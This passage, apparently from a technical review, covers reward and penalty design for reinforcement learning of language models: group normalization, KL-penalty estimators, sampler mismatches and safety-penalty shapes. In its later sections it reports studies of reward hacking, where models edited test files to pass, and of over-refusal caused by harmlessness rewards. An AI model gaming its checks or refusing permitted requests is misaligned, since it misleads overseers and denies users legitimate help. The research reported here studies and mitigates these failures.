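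MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, so multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect. If a developer writes the penalty as λ·length, λ cancels in every group, not only in those where every answer is correct. With the same model, a language model judge preferred translations produced after MO-GRPO training to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

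Like the method of Girgis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' *GDPO* avoids this by applying the weights after normalizing each term separately. It then rescales the whole batch by the same factor. Small differences in length still count as much as large ones, though, because *GDPO* divides each group's lengths by their own standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, on a task where the model had to call software tools in a required format. The model learned to make the calls about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format.

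### Is the penalty or the training method at fault?

The same NVIDIA group had earlier argued in *DLER* that researchers blame the penalty for damage that poor optimization causes. To make the case, Liu, Dong and colleagues used the crudest penalty available, truncation at 4,000 tokens, and changed the training method instead. They identified three problems:

- Cutting answers off makes rewards noisier, which distorts advantages that depend on one group's standard deviation. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.
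- GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning, so the model explored less. They raised the upper limit.
- At the start of training, nearly half of the questions had no answer that earned a reward, mostly because all 16 were too long. Later, close to 40% had only successful answers. They discarded both kinds of group.

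With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five tests. The team then replaced truncation with three other length penalties. All the best combinations of accuracy and length came from models trained with the new method, and changing the penalty only shifted the balance between accuracy and length.

This is good evidence that the training method matters, but it is weaker evidence about penalty shape than it seems. According to *DRPO*, two of the three replacements, L1-Max and Laser, give wrong answers no credit for being short, and truncation doesn't either. The team didn't test a plain linear penalty on all answers, the kind most likely to do damage. Two of the changes, discarding uniform groups and using the batch's standard deviation, also fix the problem that *APR* describes. The explanations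 therefore overlap, since group normalization is part of the optimization and also determines how much a given penalty counts.

A result in *DLER* shows that a model can shorten its answers without a dissimilarity bonus. Before the team began discarding uniform groups, the average answer settled at about 2,000 tokens, even though truncation at 4,000 tokens gives no extra reward for shorter answers. *DLER* suggests that the model adapted too closely to easy questions. The model may also have learned to stay well below the limit so that fewer answers were cut off.

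Other teams' tests of DLER gave mixed results. Liu, Dong and colleagues report 55.6% on AIME 2024 for their 7-billion-parameter DLER model and 55.4% for the original model. Li, Lou and colleagues measured 49.5% for the same DLER model and 52.4% for the original. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Chang and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and found that the DLER models had the highest average accuracy, ahead of the APR models.

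Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give some support to the view that a length penalty's shape matters little. They trained one model with three kinds of length control, including DRPO and Arora and Zanette's penalty, in otherwise matched conditions. With all three, accuracy on mathematics was highest at an intermediate length and then leveled off or fell. On a second model, a penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 19.5% to 24.7% while cutting the average answer from over 12,000 tokens to about 6,600. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct more often, but it also made individual answers differ from that answer more often. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy just by moving a model toward a better length, so comparing two penalties at different lengths can be misleading.

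To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same model with several penalty shapes and several training methods, adjusting each penalty weight until the average lengths match. If a plain linear penalty still reduced accuracy under the better training method, the penalty's shape would be the cause. If it didn't, DLER's explanation would be right.

The closest existing experiment, in *GDPO*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using discarding and the higher update limit throughout. It varied whether the length reward went to every answer under 4,000 tokens or only to correct ones, and whether the program normalized the total reward or each reward separately.

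| Who gets the length reward | Normalization | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Any short answer | Total | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Any short answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% |
| Only correct short answers | Total | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% |
| Only correct short answers | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% |

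On AIME, separate normalization raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points and reduced the share of overlong answers, so the gain can't have come from longer answers. Restricting the reward to correct answers raised accuracy by a similar amount, but many more answers exceeded the limit. That gain may have come from no longer rewarding short wrong answers, or from giving the model more room to reason. Neither change made much difference on the easier MATH problems.

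## The KL penalty, where the bonus does useful work

A KL penalty discourages distance from the reference model. But training programs usually estimate the penalty one token at a time, and the estimate for a single token can be negative. The model then earns a bonus for writing a token to which it assigns a lower probability than the reference model does. This resembles other dissimilarity bonuses, but the penalty can't work properly without it.

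### How a negative penalty pulls the model back

The simplest estimate for a sampled token is

K1 = log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI used K1 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that K1 can be negative for individual tokens although its average is correct.

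In an earlier example, the reference model opened its replies with an apology half the time and the trained model did so 90% of the time. Suppose the remaining replies all open with a direct answer, so the share of direct answers fell from 50% to 10%. When the model samples an apology, K1 is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, so the reward falls by 0.59β. When it samples a direct answer, K1 is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the reward rises by 1.61β. The average of K1 is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37, which is the KL divergence.

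The average reward from the penalty is −0.37β. Relative to that baseline, the direct answer's advantage is 1.98β and the apology's is −0.22β, so training makes direct answers more common again. As they recover, the bonus shrinks to 0.51β when they reach 30% and to zero when they reach 50%. A harm score doesn't correct itself like this, because an answer with a low harm score gets the same bonus however often the model gives it.

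The average penalty can't be negative as long as the model samples from its own probabilities. For any positive number x, log x ≤ x − 1. Setting x = π_ref/π and averaging over the model's own tokens gives

E[log(π_ref/π)] ≤ E[π_ref/π] − 1

The average on the right is the sum of π · (π_ref/π) over all tokens the model can produce. This is a sum of reference probabilities, so it is at most 1. The left side is therefore zero or less, and the average of K1, which is the negative of the left side, is zero or more. A model can get a large bonus on a rare token, but it seldom samples that token, and moving probability from it to other tokens raises the penalty on them.

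### An estimate that is never negative

K1 is a noisy measurement. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared estimates on two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005 and found that K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value. The post proposes another estimate, now known as K3:

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

The added part, π_ref/π − 1, averages zero, so K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative, by the inequality above. In the same test, K3's standard deviation was only 1.4 times the true value. With a true divergence of 0.5, the two standard deviations were closer, at 2 times the true value for K1 and 1.7 times for K3.

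In the apology example, K3 is 0.14 for an apology and 5 − 1 − 1.61 = 2.39 for a direct answer. The average is again 0.37, so K3 measures the drift correctly. But when K3 is subtracted from the reward, the direct answer gets a penalty of 2.39β and the apology only 0.14β, so their advantages are −2.02β and +0.22β. Training therefore makes direct answers even rarer, which is the opposite of what developers want. If they fell to 1%, the penalty for each one would be 45β.

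Developers can also put the estimate in the loss, the formula that the training program is designed to minimize. The program then calculates how the estimate would change if the sampled token became more or less likely, and adjusts the model to lower the estimate. The table compares the four combinations. The middle columns show how strongly each sample makes its own opening more likely (positive) or less likely (negative). The last column shows the average effect on the logit of the direct answer, which is 0.1 × 0.9 times the difference between the middle columns. All the numbers are multiples of β.

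| Estimate and placement | Apology sampled | Direct answer sampled | Average effect on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.59 | +1.61 | +0.20 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.14 | −2.39 | −0.20 |
| K1 in the loss | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.44 | +4.00 | +0.40 |

Following the exact gradient of the divergence gives +0.20, so only K1 in the reward is right. K1 in the loss has no effect on average because the reference model's term, log π_ref, is a constant and drops out of the gradient.

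### Why a correct estimate can give the wrong gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains where the errors come from. Changing the model affects the average penalty by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often the model samples each token. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. For K1 the first effect averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward is enough, but K3 has to go in both the reward and the loss. In the table, the two K3 rows add up to the K1 reward row (−2.39 + 4.00 = 1.61), so using K3 correctly brings back the bonus of 1.61β, even though K3 itself is never negative.

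K3 in the loss still pulls the model toward the reference, but it minimizes the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at least for a single choice. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the part that Schulman added to reduce noise. Without that part, K3 would be K1, which doesn't pull the model toward the reference when used in the loss.

The opposite divergence also has a different best model. Instead of multiplying reference probabilities by exp(R/β), it gives

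π = β·π_ref / (c − R)

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example of two equally helpful answers with harm scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the standard penalty with β = 0.05 let the blander answer rise from 50% to 88%. With K3 in the loss it would settle at about 81%. The difference grows with the gap in reward. If one answer earned a full point more, the standard penalty would leave the other with about one chance in 485 million, while K3 in the loss would leave it with 2.4%. K3 in the loss is the version in *DeepSeekMath*, so common implementations of GRPO may limit the effect of a dissimilarity bonus more than the usual formula predicts.

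Tang and Munos tested whether this matters for real models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar rewards for a given amount of drift. They suggest that the model stayed close enough to the reference for the two divergences to be nearly equal. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two much further apart at the start. In that test, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

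They also point out that a token affects what the model writes later. If an unusual first word leads to unusual sentences, the penalty on those sentences should count against the first word, but a separate loss for each token leaves out this effect. Including the later penalties made the imitation faster.

### Testing the four combinations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The baseline for each answer was the average reward of four other answers to the same prompt, and they didn't divide by the standard deviation.

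- K1 in the reward trained stably.
- K3 in the loss also trained stably but produced weaker models.
- K1 in the loss made training unstable in most of the Llama runs and some of the Qwen runs. In the stable Qwen runs, it performed about the same as no penalty.
- K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse with both models at every β.

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on mathematics tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, both in relative terms. Llama scored 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher in the sciences.

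Shah and colleagues suggest that K3 in the reward may collapse because its gradient has high bias and high variance. Bias alone can't be the reason, since K3 in the loss is also biased and trains stably. The direction of the bias explains the difference better. According to a derivation in the paper's appendix, the average gradient of K3 in the reward is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term pulls the model toward the reference and the second pushes it away. In the apology example, the pull is 0.20β and the push is 0.40β, which leaves the −0.20β in the table. The two nearly cancel in this example when the model and the reference are almost identical, and the push outgrows the pull as they diverge. The paper's main text doesn't mention that the extra term pushes the model away.

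Variance probably contributes too. With β = 0.05, when the model does sample a token whose probability has fallen from 50% to 1%, the penalty is about 2.25 points, more than twice the reward for a correct answer.

In a further experiment with Qwen at β = 0.1, the researchers put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct. Training no longer collapsed, and the model did better than with K3 in the loss alone. This supports the derivation, but it doesn't show whether bias or variance harmed training more, because adding the loss term cancels the part of each token's own update that causes both, the π_ref/π part.

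Putting K1 in the reward is therefore the best supported choice. With GRPO, however, β would cancel in groups where every answer is correct, as the weight of a length penalty does.

Weakening the penalty by lowering β gave better scores in these experiments, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without any KL penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful when the model learned from answers written by older copies of itself, a common way to save time. That training was unstable without a penalty, and both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilized it.

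### When the sampler leaves tokens out

The proof that the average penalty can't be negative assumes that the model samples from its own probabilities. Many text generators alter those probabilities, for example by blocking some tokens. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, from the 2024 documentation for its reinforcement-learning library TRL, warns that this can turn the KL penalty into a source of reward. Exploiting that reward may be much easier for a model than learning the task.

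One such setting is a minimum length. Until the answer is long enough, the sampler ignores the end token, the marker with which a model finishes its answer. Suppose the reference model gives the end token a probability of 1%, and the trained model gives it 90%. The trained model divides the remaining 10% among the other tokens in the same proportions as before. Every other token's probability has then fallen from 0.99 of some share to 0.10 of it, so

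K1 = log(0.10/0.99) = −2.29

The model gets a bonus of about 2.3β for every token it writes before the minimum length. Over 30 tokens at β = 0.05, that is about 3.4 points. The text doesn't change, because the sampler drops the end token and rescales the other tokens' probabilities to sum to 100%. If the end token's probability rose to 99%, the bonus would be 4.6β per token.

The actual divergence between the two models at each of these positions is 3.8. With ordinary sampling, the model would produce the end token 90% of the time and incur a penalty of 4.5β each time. These penalties would far outweigh the bonuses. Blocking the token removes the penalized samples and keeps the ones that receive a bonus. If someone later used this model without a minimum length, it would usually end its reply before writing anything.

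The documentation describes this case the other way round, with the model giving the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. But even if the end token's probability fell to zero, the combined probability of the others would rise only from 0.99 to 1.00, and K1 would be +0.01, a tiny penalty. K1 turns negative only if the end token becomes more likely.

The second example in the documentation gets the direction right. Top-k sampling chooses only among the k most likely tokens. If the reference model gives its top 50 tokens a combined probability of 90%, and the trained model spreads its probability more widely and gives the same 50 only 30%, each of them adds β log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1β to the reward. Again, the text can stay the same.

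A single formula covers both cases. If μ is the distribution that the tokens really come from, then

average K1 = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

With ordinary sampling, μ equals π, so the second term is zero. When they differ, the measured penalty is negative if the sampler's distribution is closer to the reference model than to the trained model.

Training may not find this exploit as easily as the warning suggests. With K1 in the reward, the bonus is a fixed score for the sampled tokens. If all the allowed tokens earn the same bonus, the baseline cancels it, and nothing pushes the end token's probability up or holds it down, so it can drift. For instance, training that favors short answers might also make the end token more likely at positions where the sampler blocks it. K1 in the loss is riskier. It makes every sampled token less likely, which normally averages out, but the blocked end token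 is never sampled, so it gains probability from the others.

A negative reading can also cause errors in a program that adjusts β automatically. Lambert describes such a controller from the first work to train language models with human feedback. It raised β when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered β when it was below, changing it by at most 2% per update. If the reading stayed at −2.3, the controller would cut β by 87% in 100 updates, although the actual divergence was 3.8.

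Hugging Face recommends turning off everything that alters the sampling: the minimum length, the top-k limit, and the top-p limit, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability. It also suggests keeping the measured divergence between 0 and 10, and returning to these sampling settings if the divergence turns negative.

### Mismatched samplers in newer systems

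More recent training setups sample from a slightly different distribution for other reasons. They often generate a large batch of answers and then update the model several times, so the later updates use answers from an older version. They also tend to use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two can compute different probabilities for the same token.

K3 doesn't automatically fix this. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, K3 is correct on average only if the tokens come from the model whose drift it measures. With other tokens, it is still never negative, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. A positive reading can therefore be wrong too. In the end-token example, though, K3 in the loss would at least push in the right direction, because it would make each sampled token more likely, with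 a strength of 8.9β, and so take probability away from the end token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on the training of a large Chinese model, corrects K3 in the loss by multiplying it by π/π_old, where π_old is the token's probability when the model sampled it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* gives the same correction. The factor accounts for samples from an older version of the model and supplies the part of the gradient that K3 in the loss normally lacks. It also prevents some extreme updates. For a token that has fallen from 50% to 0.1%, plain K3 in the loss pushes the probability up with a strength of 499β, while the corrected version pushes with 6.2β if the model has not changed since it sampled the token.

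Another correction is for top-k and top-p sampling. DeepSeek's program records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them again when it computes the trained model's probabilities. This is meant to keep training stable, but it would also remove the bonus in the end-token example, because with the end token excluded, the other tokens would again have nearly the same probabilities as under the reference model. This lets developers keep a restricted sampler, which TRL's advice ruled out.

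The program also ignores an answer with a negative advantage if the current model's probabilities have moved too far from those the sampling software reported. Ant Group (2026) uses a similar filter on individual tokens, and finds that mismatches between the two kinds of software get worse in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

These mismatches now concern many developers more than drift from the reference model does. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM and Kimi, two recent series of Chinese models, have dropped the KL penalty. When Lambert's team trained a model to use a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final version. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

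### What happens if the penalty stops at zero

A developer who sees a negative KL penalty might replace K1 with max(0, K1), as hinge penalties do to remove the bonus from harm scores. In the apology example, the direct answer would receive no bonus instead of 1.61β, while the apology would still be penalized 0.59β. Direct answers would still recover, but the average pull toward them would be 0.05β instead of 0.20β.

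The effect is worse when the task reward works against the penalty. In the example with harm scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the blander answer earned 0.1 more than the other. The ordinary KL penalty stopped its probability at 88%, partly because the other answer earned a growing bonus as it became rare. Clipping removes that bonus, and the penalty on the blander answer can't exceed 0.05 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.035, even if the model gives it every time. This is less than its 0.1 advantage, so the blander answer always scores higher, and training continues until the other answer disappears. Removing the bonus from the KL penalty would let the dissimilarity bonus in the harm score fully determine which answer the model gives.

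Clipping the average over a batch does less damage, since with ordinary sampling that average is rarely far below zero. But it doesn't correct the error caused by altered sampling. In the end-token example, the clipped average would be 0 while the actual divergence was 3.8. To fix this, developers have to make the sampled and scored probabilities match, either by sampling without restrictions or by applying the same restrictions when they score the tokens.

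## Reward designs that avoid the bonus, and how to test for it

A KL penalty needs its bonus, but a penalty on harm or toxicity usually works better without one. Developers can remove the bonus in several ways, and they can compare these designs by checking how the reward changes when an already acceptable answer gets a lower penalty score but its quality stays the same. If the reward rises, the design still contains a dissimilarity bonus.

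The table applies nine formulas to the three answers from earlier: a good answer (T = 0.8, S = 0.1), a refusal (T = 0.3, S = 0) and a harmful answer (T = 0.9, S = 0.7). The threshold τ is 0.5. The last column shows how much reward the good answer would gain if its harm score fell from 0.1 to 0 and nothing else changed.

| Design | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer | Gain from extra distance |
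|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty: T − 6S | 0.20 | 0.30 | −3.30 | 0.60 |
| Hinge: T − 6·max(0, S − 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Flat penalty: T, minus 1 if S > 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Saturating penalty: T − 6·σ(20(S − 0.5)) | 0.80 | 0.30 | −4.99 | 0.002 |
| Gate: T if S ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Product: T·(1 − S) | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Leveled product: T·min(1, 2(1 − S)) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0 |
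| Cap: T if S ≤ 0.5, otherwise −1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Priority order: σ(T), plus 1 if S ≤ 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 0.71 | 0 |

The linear penalty's weight of 6 is deliberately too high; any weight between 0.17 and 5 would put the good answer first. The other eight designs put the good answer first here. However, the saturating penalty and the plain product still reward extra distance, and the leveled product ranks the harmful answer above the refusal.

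### Hinges and flat penalties

How well a hinge penalty works depends on its threshold. With λ at 6 and a threshold of 0.75, the harmful answer would receive no penalty and score highest. A threshold of 0.02 would subtract 0.48 from the good answer's reward and leave it barely above the refusal. Developers therefore need labeled examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers to set the threshold, as in the rectified method of Peng and colleagues, and they have to check it again whenever they retrain the classifier.

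A flat penalty needs only a yes-or-no detector, but it is the same size however far an answer is over the threshold. Suppose all of a model's answers to some prompt are over it. One has T = 0.6 and S = 0.55, and another has T = 0.9 and S = 0.95. A flat penalty of 1 gives them rewards of −0.4 and −0.1, so training favors the more harmful answer. The hinge penalty reverses the order, with rewards of 0.3 and −1.8.

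*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a flat penalty on cheating. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it could rewrite both its solution file and the file that tested the solution. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate above 96%.

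With the penalty, an honest solution earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and one that passed by cheating earned 1 − p. The researchers tried p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cheating fell below 20% while the share of problems solved honestly kept rising, and larger penalties worked better. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced cheating, but honest success fell to zero with the stricter prompt and was near 40% with the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with honest success at about 78%.

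The penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty rose.

A cheating answer still earned more than an honest failure in this experiment. At p = 0.75, cheating earns 0.25, so an honest attempt does better on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At p = 0.25, that threshold rises to 75%. Group normalization makes this worse on problems the model can't solve, because if a group contains only cheating answers and honest failures, training reinforces the cheating at any p below 1. This may explain why some cheating survived.

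The detector was also unusually good, since a program could find every cheat by checking whether the files had changed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, had to rely on a monitor based on the model's internal activity. They penalized only the tokens it flagged and gave heavily flagged answers no reward for passing tests. Reward hacking stayed low in all three training runs, and the models solved more problems honestly than models trained without the monitor.

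### Rewards that level off

A saturating reward rises steeply while answers are poor and flattens once they are good. Wang and colleagues proposed this version in 2024:

u = log σ(R − R_ref)

Here R is an answer's reward-model score and R_ref is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. u rises about as fast as R when an answer scores well below the reference, but hardly rises when it scores well above. In the paper's example, two answers have 99% and 99.9% chances of beating the reference. Training on R would multiply the better answer's relative probability by about ten, while training on u multiplies it by only 1.01.

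If the two judgments are independent, adding u for helpfulness to u for harmlessness gives the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both. A very high harmlessness score can no longer make up for poor helpfulness. In the earlier example, where two answers tied at 4.4 on raw scores, the new sum favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. After training on raw harmlessness scores, the model often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, much as Anthropic's assistants had in 2022. Training on u made this much less common. Both rewards rank any two answers to a prompt in the same order, so the difference must come from how much each reward rises for a given improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding extra harmlessness changes what a model writes. But the transform also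 shifts training effort toward prompts the model handles badly, which may account for part of the change.

How much of the bonus remains depends on the choice of reference. When training for harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A helpful answer that scores slightly worse than this refusal lies on the steep part of the curve, so the reward still pushes the model toward refusing. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they used the original model's median harmlessness score instead.

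*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several transforms on a 2-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method drops the logarithm and uses σ(R − R_ref), which stays between 0 and 1. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the ones it gave before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
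|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| log σ(R − R_ref) | 47.6% |
| Raw score, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(R − R_ref) | 70.8% |

The clipped reward failed even though it had an upper limit, probably because the limit moved. As the model's scores rose, the running average rose with them, so the model could always gain more. In a separate test, a lower fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced reward hacking.

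Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help mainly by stabilizing the extra network that estimates the baseline in older training methods. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no such network. Group normalization may also explain the smaller benefit. Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. Using σ(R − R_ref) as the reward shrinks the bonus, leaving the four rewards less than 0.01 apart. Normalization then enlarges it again by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91.

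The plain sigmoid also flattens at the bottom, so making a terrible answer slightly less terrible barely raises the reward. This is a drawback for a harm penalty, and the version with the logarithm avoids it.

### Gates and products

A gate lets one score count only when another meets a condition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent that collected bonuses for good habits while its answers got worse. Changing the reward weights didn't stop this, but giving the bonuses only for correct answers did. *StructReward* (2026) uses the same kind of gate for models that reason about pictures. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for correct formatting, however many of its steps match a reference solution. A correct answer in the right format earns between 0.35 and 1.21.

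If the model hardly ever answers correctly, a reward gated on correctness gives it almost nothing to learn from. In that case, *What Broke & Why* recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

Gates also make mistakes. *RoboStep* (2026) measured the effect of such mistakes on simulated robots, using a gate that checks whether the robot has finished one step before it starts the next. With no gate errors, the robots succeeded 94.0% of the time. When the gate wrongly rejected 30% of finished steps, success fell to 66.0%. When it wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps, success fell to 21.8%, because the robot moved on and could not retry the unfinished step. A safety gate that wrongly accepts the harmful answer in the table would give it the full reward of 0.9.

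When scores can only be 0 or 1, multiplying them is the same as gating, as Li, Lou and colleagues note. With finer scores, a high score still can't make up for a zero, but part of the bonus remains. The good answer in the table gains 0.08 by lowering its harm score to 0. This gain disappears if every acceptable answer gets a safety score of 1. In the reward h · s that Yuan and colleagues describe, answers that fully comply with OpenAI's policy get that score. If acceptable answers all score 1, the safety score has to fall steeply past the threshold. It doesn't in the leveled product, where the harmful answer keeps a safety score of 0.6 and earns more than the refusal.

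Multiplying the task score T by the safety score gives less safe answers a higher reward when T is negative. An unhelpful answer with T = −2 earns −2 if its safety score is 1, but −1 if its safety score is 0.5.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a training method that shrinks every reward term when the robot breaks a constraint. The paper explains that penalties for using power and moving abruptly would shrink too, and would be smallest exactly when the robot was doing something forbidden. It therefore replaces them with positive rewards for saving power and moving smoothly. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* has a small flaw of the same kind. An unsafe answer with one faulty lookup request scores −0.4, but if its format is also badly wrong, that score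 is multiplied by zero and rises to 0.

Adding a constant to T removes the negative scores, but the constant matters when the reward is a product:

(T + c)(1 − S) = T(1 − S) − cS + c

Adding c therefore introduces a linear penalty with weight c. In the three-answer example, any c above 4.2 ranks the refusal first. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a developer who multiplies them unintentionally chooses a penalty weight.

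### Caps and priority orders

A cap on the reward for unsafe answers keeps them below safe ones, regardless of how well they score on the task. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and scores safe answers for helpfulness. The hybrid reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment used one cap for unsafe answers and another for refusals.

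Setting the cap too low can make training reinforce a refusal almost as strongly as a good answer. If the model samples the three answers in the table and the harmful one gets −0.1, group normalization gives the good answer an advantage of 1.27 and the refusal −0.09. If the harmful one gets −10, the advantages are 0.76 and 0.66, because the difference in helpfulness between the good answer and the refusal is small compared with the gap between them and the harmful answer. A very large flat penalty has the same effect.

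A cap also fails if a safe answer can score below it, which is possible with reward-model scores because they have no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues keep the helpfulness part of their reward at zero or above because negative scores for weak but safe answers could interfere with the safety signal.

A strict priority order compares answers on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that minimizes its expected number of rule violations before it considers its ordinary reward. A priority order has no weight to tune, but it works only if safety is scored in broad categories. If it compares raw harm scores, ties are rare and it behaves like a linear penalty with an infinite weight. The refusal, with a harm score of 0, then beats the good answer, with 0.1, however helpful the good answer is.

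Counting violations doesn't fully solve this, because the agent compares expected counts. A careful answer with a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule still ranks below a refusal with no chance of breaking one. Developers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal.

Strict orders are also hard to apply to language models. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness, but explains that it isn't feasible to finish optimizing harmlessness before starting on helpfulness. Instead, it approximates the order by building it into the pairs of answers the model learns from.

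### When a violation pays off later

A penalty that outweighs any gain within one answer may be too small for an agent that takes many steps. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) works through an example in a small simulated world. An agent earns some reward each time it does its own task, and earns 3 for bringing water to a thirsty person within two steps. If the penalty for ignoring the person is c, the agent ignores them once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. A penalty of 10 works until that reward exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 works until it exceeds 1,003.

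A large enough penalty works if the agent's possible gains are limited. Balogh proves that when the values of actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, a fixed penalty rules out every forbidden action only if it is above 2M. These values include future rewards. For example, an agent that can earn up to 1 point per step, and discounts later rewards by 5% per step, can have up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points at stake. It might need a penalty above 20, while a penalty just above 1 would be enough for a single answer.

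Multiplying the value of a forbidden action by a small positive number has a similar weakness, because a large enough reward can always make the violation worthwhile. Reducing the multiplier only raises the reward required. In Balogh's world, a one-time reward must exceed 36 with a multiplier of 0.5, and about 3,391 with a multiplier of 0.01.

Balogh therefore blocks forbidden actions outright whenever a permitted one exists. The formula in the last row of the table instead gives a permitted action with value x a score of 1 + σ(x) and a forbidden one σ(x), so permitted actions always score between 1 and 2, and forbidden ones between 0 and 1.

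Either rule has to take later harm into account. In one situation, the water is poisoned and the person can wait two steps. If the agent does its own task first, it harms nobody on that step, but all its choices on the next step are harmful. It therefore has to replace the water immediately, which a check on immediate harm wouldn't require. Balogh could define harm in advance and calculate the consequences of every action in this small world, but developers of language models have to estimate both.

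### Penalties on habits a reward model favors

Two studies from 2026 penalized habits that a reward model wrongly favored, and one of them directly compared subtraction with its alternatives. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started with a model already trained with RLHF, reconstructed the reward it seemed to be following, and split that reward into many small features. Some features, such as refusal phrases, hedging and padding, were unusually active in bad answers that had scored well. The study then tested four ways of retraining the model. Three changed the reward by dropping those features, subtracting them, or limiting their average with an adjustable weight. The fourth fine-tuned the model on its own answers that had scored well without relying much on those features.

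| Method | Gap between measured and true reward | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Features dropped | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Features subtracted | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Features limited | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuned on selected answers | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

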